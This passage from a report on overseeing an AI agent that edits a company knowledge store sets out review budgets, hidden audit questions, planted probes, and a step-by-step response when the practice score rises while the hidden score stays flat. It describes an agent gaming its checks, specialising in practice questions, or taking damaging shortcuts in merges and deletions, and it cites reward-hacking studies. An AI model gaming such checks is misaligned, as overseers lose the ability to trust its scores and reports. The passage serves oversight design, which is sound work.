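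The baseline comparison would soon become useless without audit upkeep, even though upkeep itself doesn't find faults. With 67 new questions a month, each question stays in use for about a year. Developers get one pass/fail result a month, which limits score inflation to about 9 points over a year. The audit and the comparison use the same questions, reader and judge, so they should count as one check in Su's formula.

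Six hours are enough for the baseline comparison because software runs it. Each quarter, experts spend four hours reading 48 answers that only the frozen copy got right. They spend the other 14 hours checking the judge's marks and copying employees' own updates into the frozen store. Making the comparison much more precise would take more questions rather than more hours.

Probes cover situations that may not arise in the sampled edits for months. The invented edits test the assumption that reviewers catch two-thirds of the harm. If reviewers catch only a third, the chance of finding the merge problem within a month falls from 74% to about 49%.

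At €40 an hour, the plan costs €2,400 a month, or 11 cents per question. To cover this, the agent has to save readers ten seconds per question in addition to the 16 seconds that cover its own running costs.

Set-up takes longer than a month. Writing the 800 audit questions and the 300 critical ones takes 208 hours and costs about €8,300. The company should pay for this work separately before the agent starts. If the hours came out of the monthly budget instead, the agent would make roughly 14,000 edits before the audit was ready.

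### If the agent retrains every week

Now suppose a program retrains the agent every week on its scores. A new shortcut can then spread through the store within days, and last month's reviews tell the company little about this week's version. The 60 hours could change like this:

| Check | Usual plan | Weekly retraining | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled review | 30 | 35 | Each version needs its own sample |
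| Audit-set upkeep | 14 | 20 | More versions and more alarms wear out the questions faster |
| Baseline comparison | 6 | 2 | Software compares the stores weekly, and experts read 24 lost answers a month |
| Probes | 10 | 3 | A full new round for every version would take 27 hours a week |

Each week, reviewers read all 30 deletions and a random 45 of the other edits. If a new version harms 5% of those other edits, reviewers have a 78% chance of finding an example in its first week and 95% within two weeks. The 20 hours of upkeep are enough for 100 new questions a month, so a question lasts eight months instead of a year. Three hours are enough for only nine plants, so the company should use them for the most harmful mistakes, such as deleting a safety procedure.

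Keeping the hidden audit, the reviews and the probes out of the training reward matters more than the exact hours. The choice of checks used in the reward also matters. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that when an agent trains against a check, a less accurate check with random errors can hold up better than a more accurate one whose errors follow a pattern.

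Under this plan, nine planted mistakes a month are too few to cover six types well, and experts have little time left to check the judge's marks. If the company can't accept these limits, retraining once a month would help more than rearranging the hours.

### If a fixed agent serves one department

A department with a twentieth of the company's traffic might see 50 edits and 250 questions a week. If the agent's model, instructions and memory never change, and nobody selects between versions, scoring the agent creates almost no pressure to game the checks. The company can then reuse the same hidden questions as long as their answers are correct, and it doesn't need to rotate metrics.

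In the first month, set-up takes 60 hours, of which 33 go to the 200 questions and 27 to a full round of probes. After that, ten hours a month are enough. Reviewers spend eight of them checking every merge, every deletion and about 35 other edits. The other two are for correcting outdated answers and reading the results of a twice-yearly baseline comparison. With 200 questions, this comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more, so it can reveal a serious decline but not a small gain.

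Even ten hours of review cost 37 cents per question here, or 33 seconds of an employee's time. The company should keep the full ten hours for a department where mistakes do serious harm, such as legal, but where they do little harm it could review only merges and deletions, which takes about four and a half hours.

The company has to check that the agent really does stay the same, because a provider may update the model behind it, or the agent may keep notes on which edits people accepted. If either happens, the company needs new probes. If developers start choosing between versions, the company should return to the larger plan.

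### When the everyday score rises but the hidden one stays flat

Over six weeks, accuracy on the developers' practice questions rises from 79% to 84%, while accuracy on the 800 hidden questions stays at 79%. The company should follow a procedure it wrote in advance and stop using the practice score for decisions until it knows why the scores diverged.

**1. Ruling out noise.** The people who hold the hidden set run the current store and the store from six weeks ago on the same 800 questions. If one answer in ten changes between right and wrong, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, which is small enough to conclude that the 5-point gain in the practice score is missing from the hidden questions. With only 100 hidden questions, the margin would be 6.2 points, and the hidden result could be consistent with the practice gain. In *CleanScore* (2026), an audit of 100 mathematics questions put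 97% of pairs of AI models in the same order as the full audit of 200, but no smaller audit could reliably separate two models that were one point apart. The practice score may also be too high because the developers chose a version that scored well by luck, so they should retest the current version on practice questions they haven't used.

**2. Rule out drift.** The holders then score the frozen copy again, using current reference answers:

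- If both stores have fallen by about the same amount, the likely cause is the judge, the reader, the search software or a harder set of questions.
- If only the frozen copy has fallen, the facts have probably changed and the agent has kept up. The flat score then conceals a real benefit.
- If the frozen copy hasn't moved, the agent's lead hasn't grown, and the company should look for a cause in the edits.

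The judge can also become less reliable when the type of error changes. In a test by Zhou and Lin, three judges seemed safe on self-contradictory sentences but accepted up to 43% of false claims when the errors were wrong numbers. Experts should therefore regrade a new sample of answers before anyone relies on the judge's marks.

**3. Finding the cause.** The company can test its weekly snapshots on the hidden questions to find out when the scores separated. Gallego did this with three of the runs on GPU programs. The visible and hidden scores rose together until one particular change, after which the visible score kept rising and the hidden one fell below its starting point. An early rise in both scores therefore doesn't guarantee that the hidden score will keep rising. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the same thing in a simplified simulation. When 10% of responses were gamed at the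 start, true accuracy rose along with the score. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

Reviewers then read edits from the week when the scores separated, starting where the hidden losses cluster. Gaming can be concentrated in a few tasks. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a judge model reviewed 500 passing runs on a programming test and flagged 24 as gamed, all on 10 of the 89 tasks. Counting those 24 as failures lowered the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

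The other checks help to separate the possible causes:

| What else has changed | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find no more harm than before | The agent has specialised in the practice questions | Replace the practice questions |
| Harmful merges or deletions have increased | The agent is taking a damaging shortcut | Pause that type of edit |
| Single edits look fine, but readers need more searches | New pages are crowding the search results | Pause new pages |
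| The reader has the right page but misreads it | The hidden questions leave little room for curation to help | Leave the agent running and improve the reader |

**4. Pause or revert.** The response should match the harm. If the agent has specialised, the company can keep the current version running and refuse new versions until the hidden score improves. If the agent has damaged a critical document, the company should restore the document the same day and stop all merges and deletions, but let the agent keep repairing links.

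Suppose the scores diverged three weeks ago and the agent has made 210 merges since. Reviewers read 40 and find five that lost a fact, which suggests about 26 bad merges in total, or 39 if reviewers miss a third of them. Reading all 210 would take over 52 hours, nearly the whole month's budget. Undoing all of them is faster if the company has kept the original pages. This restores the lost facts but brings back some duplicates for a while, and someone has to reapply any corrections that employees made to the merged pages. Restoring the whole store to an old snapshot would be a mistake, because that would also erase good edits and everything people have written since.

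**5. Repairing the agent without teaching it the hidden test.** Developers need to know what went wrong, and the company can tell them without revealing the hidden questions. For example, it can report that merges are losing exceptions and share examples from the reviewed edits. It can also release the 200 questions it was going to replace that quarter anyway, as long as none closely resembles a question that stays hidden.

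The developers then work on the practice set, and the holders test the finished repair once. If it fails, the developers should try a different idea instead of adjusting the same one until it passes. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why, using a test for whether an AI system has the right goals. Suppose one idea in ten works, and the test passes 90% of good results and 10% of bad ones. If the developers discard every failure and draw another idea at random, a passing result has a 50% chance of being good. If they train the system to pass and the test is easy to evade, the chance may stay at 10%.

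This example only roughly matches real repairs. Ideas from one team often fail for the same reason, and repeated attempts give bad repairs more chances to pass. If each bad repair has a 10% chance of passing, at least one of three will pass 27% of the time, and at least one of ten 65% of the time. The company should therefore allow perhaps three attempts before it writes new questions, and log each result as a leaked bit.

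A reply to that post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that keeping a test out of training isn't always best. If seeing every hidden failure raised the share of good repairs from 10% to 70%, the first repair developers made after seeing them would be more likely to be good than one that passed a test they had never seen, even though the old test could no longer confirm it. A company that can make only one attempt might reasonably release the whole set to its developers, but it would then have to write new questions before trusting any score.

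When the repaired agent resumes merging, the company can limit it to 20 merges a week and have reviewers read every one, which takes five hours. If they find no lost facts in the first 60 merges, the true share of merges that lose facts could still be about 5%, or 7% if reviewers overlook a third of the bad ones. The company should raise the limit gradually and keep the original pages until the next quarterly comparison.
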